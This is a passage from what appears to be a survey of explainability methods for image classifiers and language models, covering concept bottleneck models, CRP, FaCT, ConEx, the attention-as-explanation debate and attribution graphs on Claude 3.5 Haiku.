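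3. A linear layer learns to turn the encoder's feature map into one map per concept that matches these scores.
4. The model pools each concept map, and a linear head with few non-zero weights computes the classes.

The result is like the zebra classifier with every channel named. For each prediction, it shows the concepts that contributed most, with a heatmap for each.

On ImageNet, SALF-CBM was 75.3% accurate, compared with 72.0% for an earlier model that scores concepts for the whole image and 76.1% for the original network with its ordinary head. SALF-CBM's heatmaps also matched the outlines of objects better than heatmaps from six saliency methods on two of three measures. They classified 76.9% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 73.0% for the best of the six.

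In the outline test, however, Benou and Riklin Raviv replaced the concepts with class names, such as "an image of a goose". The test shows that the method can find a goose, but not that it can find a property such as "long neck". They did ask people to rate whether 20 of the model's units matched their names, using the five images that activated each unit most. The units scored significantly better than those of the original network. As with ACE and CRAFT, though, agreement on a name doesn't prove that the name is right.

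One of the paper's examples shows why the concept names need more testing. The model mistook a traffic light for a parking meter. Raising two concepts in that region, "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color", changed the answer to "traffic light". But a single photograph can't show the ability to change color. The unit with that name must respond to something visible that CLIP associates with those words, and the explanation doesn't show what it is.

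SALF-CBM also leaves the encoder unchanged, and Benou and Riklin Raviv call its features "black-box". Each position in a feature map can depend on a large part of the image, as Carmichael and colleagues found for prototype networks. CLIP's scores also depend on a region's surroundings, because the red circle marks the region without hiding the rest of the image. A concept map can therefore highlight the tail even if the evidence came partly from the head.

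Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SL-CBM*, train for locality more directly. Their model computes a map for each concept and uses the maps in predicting the concepts. Training rewards correct classes and correct concepts, and penalises maps that aren't sparse. The map for a class is a weighted sum of the concept maps:

S_l = Σ_c w_lc · S_c

S_c is the map for concept c, and w_lc is the weight of that concept for class l.

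SL-CBM had the highest accuracy of the models compared on photographs from ten classes, in which people had outlined 18 attributes such as horns and tails. It scored 90.2% for concepts and 99.1% for classes. Its results for locating concepts were mixed. The table compares its concept maps with those of CSS, an earlier model, using three scores that also take classification accuracy into account.

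| Measure | SL-CBM | CSS |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, as a share of the combined area of map and outline | 16.2% | 17.1% |
| Overlap, as a share of the average area of map and outline | 24.4% | 25.8% |
| Overlap, as a share of the highlighted area | 44.6% | 39.3% |

Zhang and colleagues claim that SL-CBM surpasses the other methods in locality, but CSS was slightly ahead on two of the three measures. More than half of what SL-CBM highlighted was outside the right region. The comparison also mixes differences between the models with differences in how the maps were made, because SL-CBM produced its own maps and the maps for CSS came from Grad-CAM.

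A compact map isn't necessarily in the right place either. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Your Concepts*, make concept maps compact by multiplying each one by a mask

m(u, v) = exp(−((u − μ_x)² + (v − μ_y)²) / 2σ²)

Here (μ_x, μ_y) is the map's highest point, and σ shrinks during training until only a small area around that point counts. Accuracy on birds was only slightly lower than an ordinary network's (76.1% against 76.7%). But if the network predicts "red wing" from the head, the highest point may be on the head, and the mask would then produce a compact map of the wrong part.

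SALF-CBM and SL-CBM both name concepts and show where they appear in the image, while most methods in the earlier sections don't do both. Neither explains how the encoder computes the features from which each method derives its concepts. SL-CBM uses a pre-trained image encoder and leaves it fixed.

### When a partial explanation is enough

A defender of these models could reply that few people need to know how an encoder works. A radiologist who wants to correct a wrong concept needs only the list of concepts and a way to change them. The correction enters the model after g, so it works the same way whether g's error was caused by a shadow, a label or a rare disease.

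*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes networks that turn an image into a caption and then classify the caption. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on images from the 20 most misclassified classes. The experimenters chose each concept from the correct class, so a user who didn't know the correct class would probably achieve a smaller gain.

In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the researchers raised the values of concepts present in an image, then repeated the experiment with the links between names and units shuffled as a control. They conclude that the improvement depended on the names matching the right units, not just on raising some of the values.

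Correcting a model's concepts can fail when the concepts don't match their names. Koh and colleagues trained one joint knee model with a very low λ, so its concepts fitted the labels poorly, and correcting them raised its error slightly. When Zhang and colleagues corrected concepts in three bird models, SL-CBM improved, but CSS and another earlier model got worse. They believe this is because SL-CBM learned its concepts more faithfully.

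Even a complete list of a concept bottleneck model's concepts and weights can't rule out a hidden cue. Suppose a hospital uses such a model for chest X-rays, and its "enlarged heart" unit responds partly to the word "portable" in the image, like the network in Rudin's example. The unit learned this cue because sicker patients more often need portable equipment. For most patients the unit is right, so the radiologist sees "enlarged heart: present" and has nothing to correct. The list would look the same if the unit had used only the heart.

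High concept accuracy wouldn't rule out the cue either, because Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a model can achieve it with spurious correlations if the test images share them with the training images. A heatmap for each concept might reveal a label in the corner, but not a cue that covers the whole image, such as the compression marks in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) presents a benchmark for these models and distinguishes two kinds of intervention, one for each purpose. A user can correct the predicted concept, or edit the input so that the concept appears or disappears. Correcting the prediction tests only f, while editing the image also tests g, because a unit that really detects red wings should change when someone repaints the wing but not when someone changes the background.

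Koh and colleagues ran a test of this kind by pasting birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species appeared in one type of place during training and another during testing. An ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, compared with 48–50% for the three bottleneck models. Each concept appeared in several types of place because several species share it, which made the background a less useful clue. The bottleneck therefore reduced reliance on the background, but the researchers needed edited photographs to show how much remained, and they tested only the one cue they had thought to change.

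## Methods that show both the location and the feature

SALF-CBM and SL-CBM draw a heatmap for each concept, but they start from a closed encoder's features. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) and FaCT follow each concept back through the encoder to the pixels. They can also trace a concept to simpler ones in earlier layers, which partly explains how the encoder computes it. ConEx works at the last convolutional layer and gives every concept a name.

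### Splitting one map into several

LRP passes a logit back through the network and adds up everything that reaches each pixel. CRP, the method that did best in the black-border study, does the same calculation but lets relevance through only at channels the user selects. Achtibat and colleagues change LRP's rule to

R(i←j | θ) = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j if neuron j belongs to a selected channel, and 0 if it doesn't

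where θ is the set of selected channels. In the earlier LRP example, the edge channel received 3.75 from the stripes neuron and 0.25 from the grass neuron. Selecting only the stripes channel blocks the grass neuron, which leaves 3.75 for edge and −0.75 for green.

Suppose a photograph has a "dog" logit of 10, and a late layer of the network has a channel for fur, a channel for eyes and some others. CRP could split the logit like this:

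| Region | Fur | Eye | Other channels | Ordinary LRP map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Body | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

The ordinary map is strongest on the head, so a viewer might think the network recognised the dog by its face. The separate maps show that fur contributed twice as much as the eyes, and that most of the fur's contribution came from the body. Achtibat and colleagues also found fur more relevant than eyes in a real photograph of a dog.

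The separate maps add up to the ordinary one because the fractions z_ij/z_j don't depend on how much relevance is passing through. The total relevance equals the logit only if the LRP rule conserves relevance, which some common variants do only approximately.

CRP can tell models A and B apart. For the red striped scarf, model A's map for "red" has 0.5 at the top left and its map for "striped" is empty, while model B has the 0.5 in its map for "striped" and an empty map for "red". This split is exact with a linear head. In earlier layers it depends on the LRP rule, so a different rule might give fur 5 instead of 6.

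A late layer can have hundreds of channels, so CRP ranks them by relevance to the prediction and shows the top few. A user can also select channels in two layers at once, which keeps only the relevance that passes through both. In a photograph of a bee-eater, Achtibat and colleagues traced a channel they called "animal on branch" to earlier channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. The trace covers one route through the encoder for one image, and each channel along it still needs a label.

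### Choosing example images by relevance

A heatmap for channel 187 doesn't show what channel 187 detects. Researchers usually find out by looking at the images that activate the channel most, a technique called activation maximization. Achtibat and colleagues propose Relevance Maximization (RelMax), which ranks images by the channel's relevance instead:

activation: T(x) = Σ_i z_i(x), and relevance: T(x) = Σ_i R_i(x | θ)

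Both sums run over the channel's positions in image x.

The two rankings can differ even in the zebra classifier. The zebra photograph has a pooled value of 1 for stripes. Suppose another photograph shows a horse in a striped blanket on a large meadow, with pooled values of 2 for stripes and 9 for grass. Its zebra logit is 3·2 + 9 = 15 and its horse logit is −2 + 2·9 = 16, so the classifier predicts "horse". Ranking the photographs by the activation of the stripes channel puts the horse first, because its value is higher. RelMax puts the zebra first, because stripes contributed 3 to the prediction "zebra" and −2 to the prediction "horse".

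If we calculate relevance for "zebra" in both photographs, the stripes contribute 3 and 6, the same order as for activation. With a linear head, the order can change only if the class changes, because a class's weight is the same in every image. In earlier layers, a channel's effect also depends on what else is in the image, so the order can change even within a class.

In VGG-16, an older convolutional network, Achtibat and colleagues found four channels that respond to buttons and keys. Their activations partly overlapped, so some would seem redundant from activation alone. For a photograph of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and the channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth channel had little relevance for either class but was highly relevant for typewriter keyboards.

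RelMax's examples for one class can suggest too narrow a name for a channel, as the crops from ACE and CRAFT can for a concept. For instance, they might suggest "stripes" for a channel that responds to any black-and-white contrast.

### A woodpecker and a watermark

For the Northern Flicker, whose ordinary map highlighted the head, Achtibat and colleagues used CRP to separate five channels. Two channels, which they named "red spot" and "black eyes", were relevant mainly on the head. Two channels for dots covered the bird's torso, and one for elongated dots and stripes covered its wings.

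The dotted texture was the most relevant feature, although the map had drawn attention to the head. The "red spot" channel also responded to a red stripe in the tail feathers, which is easy to miss in the ordinary map.

The example images partly answer whether the network used colour or shape. The examples for "red spot" all showed something red, which suggests that colour mattered. The examples for "black eyes" were all black or brown eyes, which share both a colour and a shape, so they don't show which of the two mattered for that channel. The researchers chose the names based on their "subjective understanding" of the examples.

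For a photograph of a safe, the ordinary saliency map highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where there was a watermark. Achtibat and colleagues looked up the most relevant channels inside that band. Judging by the images that most strongly activated them, these channels seemed to respond to white strokes in general, but the examples chosen by RelMax showed white strokes in written characters.

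The researchers then set the outputs of the 20 most relevant channels to zero, one after another, and tracked the network's confidence in its four leading classes. The watermark channels had helped but weren't decisive, so the network could recognise this safe by other features. The test covers a single photograph, and the researchers mention another case in which a network depended strongly on such an artifact.

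Next, they searched for other classes in which one of these channels, number 361, was highly relevant. Photographs of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers had similar watermarks, some hard to see, and the network used them to recognise those classes. But the channel also responded to pumas' whiskers and to spider webs. Deleting it could make the network worse at recognising pumas, so the researchers suggest correcting it only for the classes affected by watermarks.

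An ordinary saliency map had already highlighted the watermark on the safe. CRP added a way to get from that photograph to other classes where people could easily have missed the problem. This result is stronger than the Northern Flicker example because anyone can check it by looking for watermarks in the photographs.

### B-cos networks

CRP adds a rule for dividing credit to a network that somebody has already trained. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, instead use a network whose own calculation supplies the division. They build on B-cos networks, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2022. A B-cos unit computes

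output = (ŵ · x) · |cos(ŵ, x)|^(B−1)

where x is the input, ŵ is the unit's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and cos(ŵ, x) is the cosine of the angle between them. B is a number the designer chooses. If it is greater than 1, the unit responds strongly only to inputs that point in nearly the same direction as its weights.

Let B = 2 and ŵ = (1, 0). For the input (3, 4), ŵ · x is 3 and the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6, so the output is 3 · 0.6 = 1.8. A plain weighted sum with the weights (0.6, 0) gives the same output, 0.6 · 3 + 0 · 4 = 1.8. The unit is a linear function whose weights depend on the input.

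A chain of B-cos layers also reduces to one weighted sum for each image, because multiplying the layers' weights together gives a single set of weights. The layers have no added constants, so every logit is exactly the sum of the pixels' contributions.

An exact sum doesn't predict what happens when the input changes. In the example, the second input contributes 0·4 = 0, but if it fell from 4 to 0, the cosine would rise to 1 and the output from 1.8 to 3. A pixel with a contribution of zero can still affect the output because it affects the weights of the other pixels.

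Like the output of a B-cos network, the output of a ReLU network without bias terms is an exact sum of contributions from the input, because each ReLU multiplies its input by either 1 or 0. The main advantage of B-cos networks is that training pushes the weights to line up with the inputs, which should make the contributions easier to recognise as parts of the image.

### FaCT's two sums

FaCT inserts a sparse autoencoder into a B-cos network and makes the rest of the network depend on it:

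1. The first B-cos layers turn the image into a feature map.
2. At each position, the autoencoder expresses the vector as a mixture of a few concepts, usually at most 16 or 32, from a dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384.
3. It rebuilds the feature map from these concepts.
4. The remaining layers compute the logits from the rebuilt map alone.

The fourth step separates FaCT from most uses of sparse autoencoders. In Kumar and Ahuja's benchmark, for example, the autoencoder only approximated a representation that the network kept using. In FaCT, the network never uses the original representation again, so anything missing from the concepts can't affect the output.

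Two sums follow from this design. The first breaks a logit into concepts, and the second breaks a concept's activation into pixels:

logit_c = Σ_k (contribution of concept k), where each contribution is Σ_ij W_ijk · U_ijk

Σ_ij U_ijk = Σ_p V_p · I_p

U_ijk is the strength of concept k at position (i, j), and W_ijk is its equivalent weight for class c in this image. In the second sum, I_p is the value of pixel input p, and V_p is its equivalent weight for the concept.

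Suppose a model gives a photograph a "school bus" logit of 8, and two concepts are active. "Wheel" has a total strength of 2.5 and a weight of 2, so it contributes 5. "Yellow" has a strength of 6 and a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 3. The front wheel's pixels might supply 1.5 of the 2.5 strength for "wheel", and the rear wheel's pixels the other 1. In Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' real example, a "yellow" concept in an early layer supplied 4.3% of the logit for "school bus".

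The same arithmetic also works between layers. For example, an early concept for curves contributed 2.9% of the activation of a later concept for wheels. This partly explains how the encoder builds its features, as CRP does when it traces "animal on branch" to wood and feathers.

### What FaCT costs and what people made of it

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested FaCT on ImageNet with two convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Accuracy fell by less than 3% compared with the same B-cos networks without the autoencoder. Processing 50,000 images took 108 to 112 seconds, compared with 104 without the autoencoder.

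They introduced the C²-score to measure whether a concept responds to the same kind of thing each time. For every image in which a concept is active, they average the features that DINOv2, a separate vision network, produces for the pixels in the concept's map. The score is high if these averages are similar from image to image. They subtract the result for random maps, because two photographs of the same class have similar features even in random regions. Random maps had a consistency of about 0.40 within a single class and almost 0 across all of ImageNet.

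FaCT's concepts scored 0.37 on average, compared with 0.09 for the individual channels of a B-cos network. FaCT's concepts were also more consistent than CRAFT's concepts and the channels that CRP uses. However, CRAFT and CRP were applied to ordinary networks, so part of that difference may come from the B-cos network. The score also can't distinguish between properties that always occur together.

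In a user study, 38 volunteers saw the ten images that activated a concept most and rated from 1 to 5 how interpretable the concept was. The study included 200 concepts from FaCT and 60 channels from a B-cos network. Participants found FaCT's concepts much more interpretable, in both early and late layers. Their ratings also agreed fairly well with the C²-score, with a correlation that was positive for all 38 people and above 0.4 for 33 of them.

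To test whether the maps helped, the study also showed some people the same images without them. On average the maps raised the ratings, by about half a point for early concepts. One concept for upward curves gained 2.5 points, probably because nobody could guess from ten whole photographs that they had those curves in common. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues show the gain for concepts that were rated low without maps. Some of those ratings will have been low by chance and would have risen anyway, so the gain may be overstated. Ratings are also a weak guide to what people have understood, as Hase and Bansal found.

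Deleting concepts, starting with the ones that contributed most, gives better evidence of faithfulness. On 400 images, the logits and the accuracy fell faster when the order came from FaCT's contributions than when it came from gradients or Sobol indices. The Sobol indices were at some disadvantage, because with so many concepts only a rough estimate was feasible, and even that took more than 32,000 runs of the network per image.

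### ConEx: starting from the names

CRP and FaCT find a feature first and leave the naming until later. *ConEx* (2026) begins with names:

1. The language model GPT-4o lists visual attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears" for a golden retriever.
2. GroundedSAM, a program that outlines whatever a text describes, looks for each attribute in the images.
3. ConEx keeps attributes that appear often enough and cover enough of the object. For ImageNet, this left 3,602 concepts.
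4. It subtracts the average representation of 100 segments showing other concepts from that of 100 segments showing the concept. The difference is the concept vector.

To explain a prediction, ConEx multiplies a map of where the concept appears by a map of what mattered:

importance of concept k at a position = M_k · Σ_h max(v_kh, 0) · S_h

M_k measures how strongly the concept is present there, from 0 to 1. S_h is the LRP relevance of channel h, and v_kh is the concept vector's entry for that channel. A final map adds up all the concepts for the class, weighting each by the relative drop in class probability when ConEx blanks out the concept's region. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 gives a weight of 0.25. Unlike the parts of a FaCT explanation, these values don't add up to the logit.

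ConEx can tell models A and B apart if each concept vector captures only its own concept. With the vector (1, 0) for "red", the importance of "red" at the scarf is 1·0.5 = 0.5 for model A and 0 for model B. But like TCAV, ConEx depends on the choice of examples. If all the red segments are also striped, the vector is (1, 1), and the importance is 0.5 for both models. Outlining the segments keeps the background out of the vector but can't separate two properties of the same surface.

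The lay summary on the *ConEx* conference page says the method could show whether a network recognised a bird's "yellow beak" or "just a random color pattern". The same problem makes this doubtful. If a network has a channel for yellow but none for beaks, segments of yellow beaks will still activate the yellow channel. The concept vector will then point along that channel, and the explanation will be "yellow beak".

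Starting from names also limits what ConEx can find. GPT-4o probably wouldn't list "watermark" as an attribute of a safe. A faithful explanation has to include any spurious correlation the network relies on, yet *ConEx* presents the exclusion of spurious correlations as a strength of its maps.

### How the results compare

*ConEx* compares its method directly with eight saliency methods. The insertion test reveals an image's pixels in the order the map ranks them, and the deletion test removes them in that order. On ImageNet with a ResNet50, ConEx scored 59.1 for insertion, where higher is better, and 8.5 for deletion, where lower is better. The next best method, Iterated Integrated Attributions, scored 58.0 and 9.5, and Grad-CAM scored 54.8 and 12.7. These tests use only the order of the pixels, so they show that ConEx is good at locating important pixels but don't test whether its concept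 names are correct.

Another test used FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts. ConEx had the best score, 0.64, for how well the importance it assigned to each part matched the effect of removing that part. On this scale, 0.5 means no relationship, so 0.64 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.28. The researchers also gave ConEx the bird's five parts as its concepts, the same parts that the benchmark removes.

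In the matching task with 58 people, participants chose correctly 72.1% of the time with ConEx, 58.5% with ACE and 34.3% with MCD. This task tests only whether the concepts are easy to recognise.

None of these experiments included CRP or FaCT, so the results don't show which of the three methods is best. The user studies also asked for different things. Only in CRP's border study did people have to work out what a network had relied on, when the researchers knew the answer. The methods differ more clearly in design:

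| | CRP | FaCT | ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a concept | A channel | An entry in the autoencoder's dictionary | A vector built from outlined segments |
| Who supplies the name | People looking at examples | People, or a labelling program | GPT-4o, in advance |
| Do the parts add up to the logit? | Yes, if the LRP rule conserves relevance | Yes | No |
| Does it work on an ordinary trained network? | Yes | No | Yes, but with heatmaps only for convolutional networks |

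### More than one concept per channel

For simplicity, CRP treats each channel as one concept, but Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that a concept is generally spread over several channels. A channel can also respond to several concepts, as channel 361 did to lettering, whiskers and webs. If a "fur" channel also responds to grass, the 6 points for "fur" in the dog example include some for grass, and CRP can't separate the two within that layer.

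Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, also find that channels and concepts don't match one to one, so they represent each concept as a weighted combination of channels. To find the weights, they train a small extra network to imitate CLIP's image vectors and score each concept by comparing its name with the network's output. They then use the gradient of that score, as in Grad-CAM. On average, 15.4% of a concept's map fell inside the region people had labelled with that concept, compared with 14.6% and 11.7% for two methods that use single channels. One of the single-channel methods did better on materials. Combining channels therefore helps a little with location, but the name depends on CLIP as well as on the classifier.

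FaCT's autoencoder is meant to separate mixed features, and the higher consistency scores suggest that it often does. But it could learn other dictionaries of concepts. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trained autoencoders on the same layer with different limits on the number of active concepts. The dictionaries had a similarity of 0.76 in an early layer and 0.70 in a late one, where 1 means identical. Two versions of FaCT could therefore give somewhat different lists of concepts for the same photograph, and each list would add up exactly to its own version's logit.

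Some dictionary entries may not correspond to anything a person could name. In early layers, a small set of concepts was active in every image, and deleting them made accuracy collapse. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues think these concepts store average features that the autoencoder needs for every reconstruction. The concepts contribute to every decision, but average features do little to explain any particular one.

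### Names, changed models and long explanations

FaCT calculates each concept's contribution exactly, but the names people give the concepts can still be wrong. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues examined a photograph of basketball that the network had classified as volleyball. Four concepts counted towards both sports, and the researchers described them as a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt and limbs. These descriptions explain the confusion far better than two similar heatmaps would. An automatic labelling program agreed about the ball and the jerseys, but labelled the other two concepts "rugby" and "flexible". The contributions are the same under either set of names, so they can't show which is right. To test the names, someone would have to edit the photograph, for example by covering the players' arms to see whether the limbs concept's activation fell.

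FaCT also explains a different network from the original. If accuracy falls by 2 percentage points, at least 2 in every 100 images get a different answer. The real number may be higher, because the autoencoder could correct some mistakes while causing others. Somebody who plans to use FaCT itself loses only a little accuracy. But a hospital that wants to know why its existing X-ray network made a mistake can't find out from FaCT. It would have to use a post hoc method such as CRP and accept that the division of credit depends on the LRP rule.

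All three methods produce more material than a single saliency map. In the last block of a ResNet50, FaCT allows 16 concepts at each of 49 positions, so an image could have up to 784. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that far fewer were enough to cover 80% of the positive contribution to a logit. But showing only those concepts makes the explanation incomplete and leaves out the evidence against the class. With Tan and colleagues' part-prototypes, three parts are easy to read, but a large residual is needed to make the sum exact.

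Tracing the concepts through earlier layers again multiplies the amount to read. If a reader follows the ten most important concepts back through three layers, and each depends on ten earlier ones, there are 10 + 100 + 1,000 links, minus any repeats. CRP's graph for "animal on branch" was readable because it showed only the strongest links. This makes the explanation of the encoder short enough to follow, but it leaves out every weaker route, including any through which a watermark might have entered.

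## Location and content in language models

Researchers have also traced features through language models, on a much larger scale than CRP and FaCT do for images. A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, a score for how well that token would continue the text. "Where" means which tokens in the text mattered, and "what" means which of their properties the model used.

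### Which word, but not which meaning

Token attribution produces saliency maps for text and can use the same formulas that score pixels, including gradients, LRP and perturbation. Many words have several meanings, and a token's score doesn't show which one the model used. A highlighted word still looks more informative than a highlighted patch of an image because it already has a name.

Suppose two hypothetical models, C and D, judge whether a text mentions a place. Model C represents "bank" only as a business that holds money, and model D only as the edge of a river. Both give "We met at the bank" a score of 2. Their attribution maps are identical, with the whole score assigned to "bank", and deleting that word lowers both scores to 0. Replacing "bank" with "shore" lowers model C's score to 0 but leaves model D's at 2. This is the same problem as in the red striped scarf example, except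 that it involves two meanings of a word rather than two properties of a surface.

More context doesn't necessarily help explain a word's score. In "We moored at the bank", a high score for "moored" might mean that the model used the word to choose the right meaning of "bank", or that "moored" counted towards the output by itself. This ambiguity may be one reason LIME's word scores barely helped the students in Hase and Bansal's study predict a model's verdicts on film reviews.

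### What an attention head does

Most language models alternate between MLP layers, which process the vector at each position separately, and attention layers, which move information between positions. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which are unrelated to the head h of an image classifier.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, analysed small models with at most two layers, all of them attention layers. They showed that an attention head performs two separable operations. If x_i is the vector at position i, the calculation is:

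1. The attention head computes a query q_i = W_Q·x_i at the position that receives information, and a key k_j = W_K·x_j at every position j that could supply it.
2. It multiplies each key by the query to get a score, s_ij = q_i · k_j.
3. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im). These weights are the attention pattern.
4. It adds W_O·W_V·(Σ_j A_ij·x_j) to the vector at position i.

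In an attention head, the matrices W_Q and W_K form the query-key circuit, which determines which positions the head copies information from. W_V and W_O form the output-value circuit, which determines what information the head copies from those positions and in what form.

Suppose that in the phrase "The river bank", two attention heads at "bank" both have scores of 0 for "The", 2 for "river" and 0 for "bank" itself. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11. Suppose also that "river" has a value of 1 for "water" and 1 for "starts with r", while the other two words have 0 for both. If one head copies only the first property and the other copies only the second, each adds 0.79 of its property to the vector at "bank". The first addition could help the model settle on the right meaning of "bank", while the second could only help with something like alliteration. The two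 attention patterns are identical, so they show where each head copies from but not what it copies.

The pattern also doesn't show why "river" scored 2. The query could have matched any noun, or only words about landscapes.

The separation affects what a model can do. Elhage and colleagues describe an attention head that, after "keep", raises the probability of both "in mind" and "at bay". Where the head attends depends on "in" or "at", and its effect on the next word depends on "keep", but no step combines all three words. The head must therefore also raise the probability of "in bay" and "at mind". They frequently found such errors in their one-layer models.

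### The dispute over attention

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) challenged many researchers' practice of treating attention patterns as explanations of a model's output. Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, with an attention layer added. The attention weights correlated only weakly with gradient scores and with the effect of leaving words out. For many texts, substituting very different weights also left the output almost the same.

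Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights chosen separately for each text don't amount to an alternative model. They trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. This worked to some extent, but the new weights were less useful than the original ones for guiding a simpler model. In their view, whether attention is an explanation depends on what one means by "explanation".

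Both papers mainly tested whether attention weights identify the words that matter, which is a question about location. Even weights that passed every such test would not show what the network copied from those words. In a model with many layers, location is also less certain, because the vector at "river" in a later layer may contain information from other words.

### From tokens to features

Sparse autoencoders can supply the missing content at each position as a list of active features, which are entries in the autoencoder's dictionary. At the word "bank", for example, one active feature might stand for riversides. But the list doesn't show which features affected the output.

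*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) connects features in an attribution graph. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but imitates the outputs of the model's MLP layers instead of rewriting a representation. The researchers worked at Anthropic, and their largest transcoder for its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active at each token.

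The nodes of the graph are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the possible outputs and some error terms. The connection from a source s to a target t has the value

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is its weight on the target. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 on a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 3. A feature's incoming connections add up to its activation, provided that the sum is above the feature's threshold.

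To make the sums exact, Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention patterns and the factors that rescale vectors between layers at their values for that prompt. They also add an error node wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP layer's output. The graph then matches the model's output exactly, but only by construction, as with the residual in Tan and colleagues' part-prototypes.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

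Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". They grouped related features by hand and found these routes through the graph:

- "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features.
- "Capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals in general.
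- "Texas" and "say a capital" together activate "say Austin" features, which raise the logit for "Austin".
- Some shortcuts skip steps. "Texas" and "say a capital" also raise the logit directly, and "Dallas" has a direct connection to "say Austin".

A token attribution map could have highlighted "Dallas" and "capital", but not "Texas", because that word isn't in the prompt. The graph at least partly answers all four questions. The tokens give the location, the features give the content, the connections to the output show how the features combine, and the connections between features show some of the computation.

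The graph describes an imitation of the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with words that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

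The replacement is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step for the state, because it changed the answer as the graph predicted. Some effects on early features also match the graph, but this is less informative because, as Lindsey and colleagues explain, their procedure guarantees the match. They therefore put most weight on changes in the output.

The features' names are also approximate. One of the "Texas" features responds to law and government in Texas, which had little to do with this question. Ameisen and colleagues checked the names of addition features more strictly by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found many mistakes in the names they had chosen from ordinary text examples. One feature responds to adding a number that ends in 6 and a number that ends in 9, but they had named it as a feature for any sum that ends in 5.

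A graph can also locate information in an unexpected place. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Changing the planned word there changed how the line ended, while the same change at other tokens had no effect. A map highlighting the line break would have shown the correct location but not the planned word. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

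### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even these examples cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

Error nodes feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so any route traced back to one ends there. The 30-million-feature transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. In one case, somebody had disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

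Another reason is size. A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the researchers remove the less influential nodes. They measure the cost with a score for how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features that remain in the graph. They call this score completeness, although it isn't the property of adding up to the output. For a prompt about an acronym, it fell as follows:

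| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The graph may also show a different mechanism from the one the model uses. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the version the graph describes, the effects one layer later were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so long chains of features are less certain than single connections.

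Attention is the most serious omission for the question of location. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model took it from those tokens. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases where this is the central question. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model's next word is "Sally", and the graph shows only that it came from the earlier "Sally". When the model answered "(B) 1945" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to the letter B but omitted the step that distinguished 1945 from the other years.

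### Why attention goes to one word

An attention score is a product of two vectors, so it can be split into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes the score as

s = Σ_i Σ_j z_i · z_j · s_ij + bias terms

where z_i and z_j are the activations of the two features, and s_ij is the fixed strength of their interaction in that attention head. In "The river bank", the score of 2 might consist of 1.5 from "word with several meanings" at "bank" paired with "landscape" at "river", and 0.5 from the same feature paired with "noun".

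Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this calculation to attribution graphs and returned to the cases that had failed. For "Aunt Sally", they found that the relevant attention heads combined a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads had copied the information that "Sally" followed "Aunt". When they removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the keys at "Sally", the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

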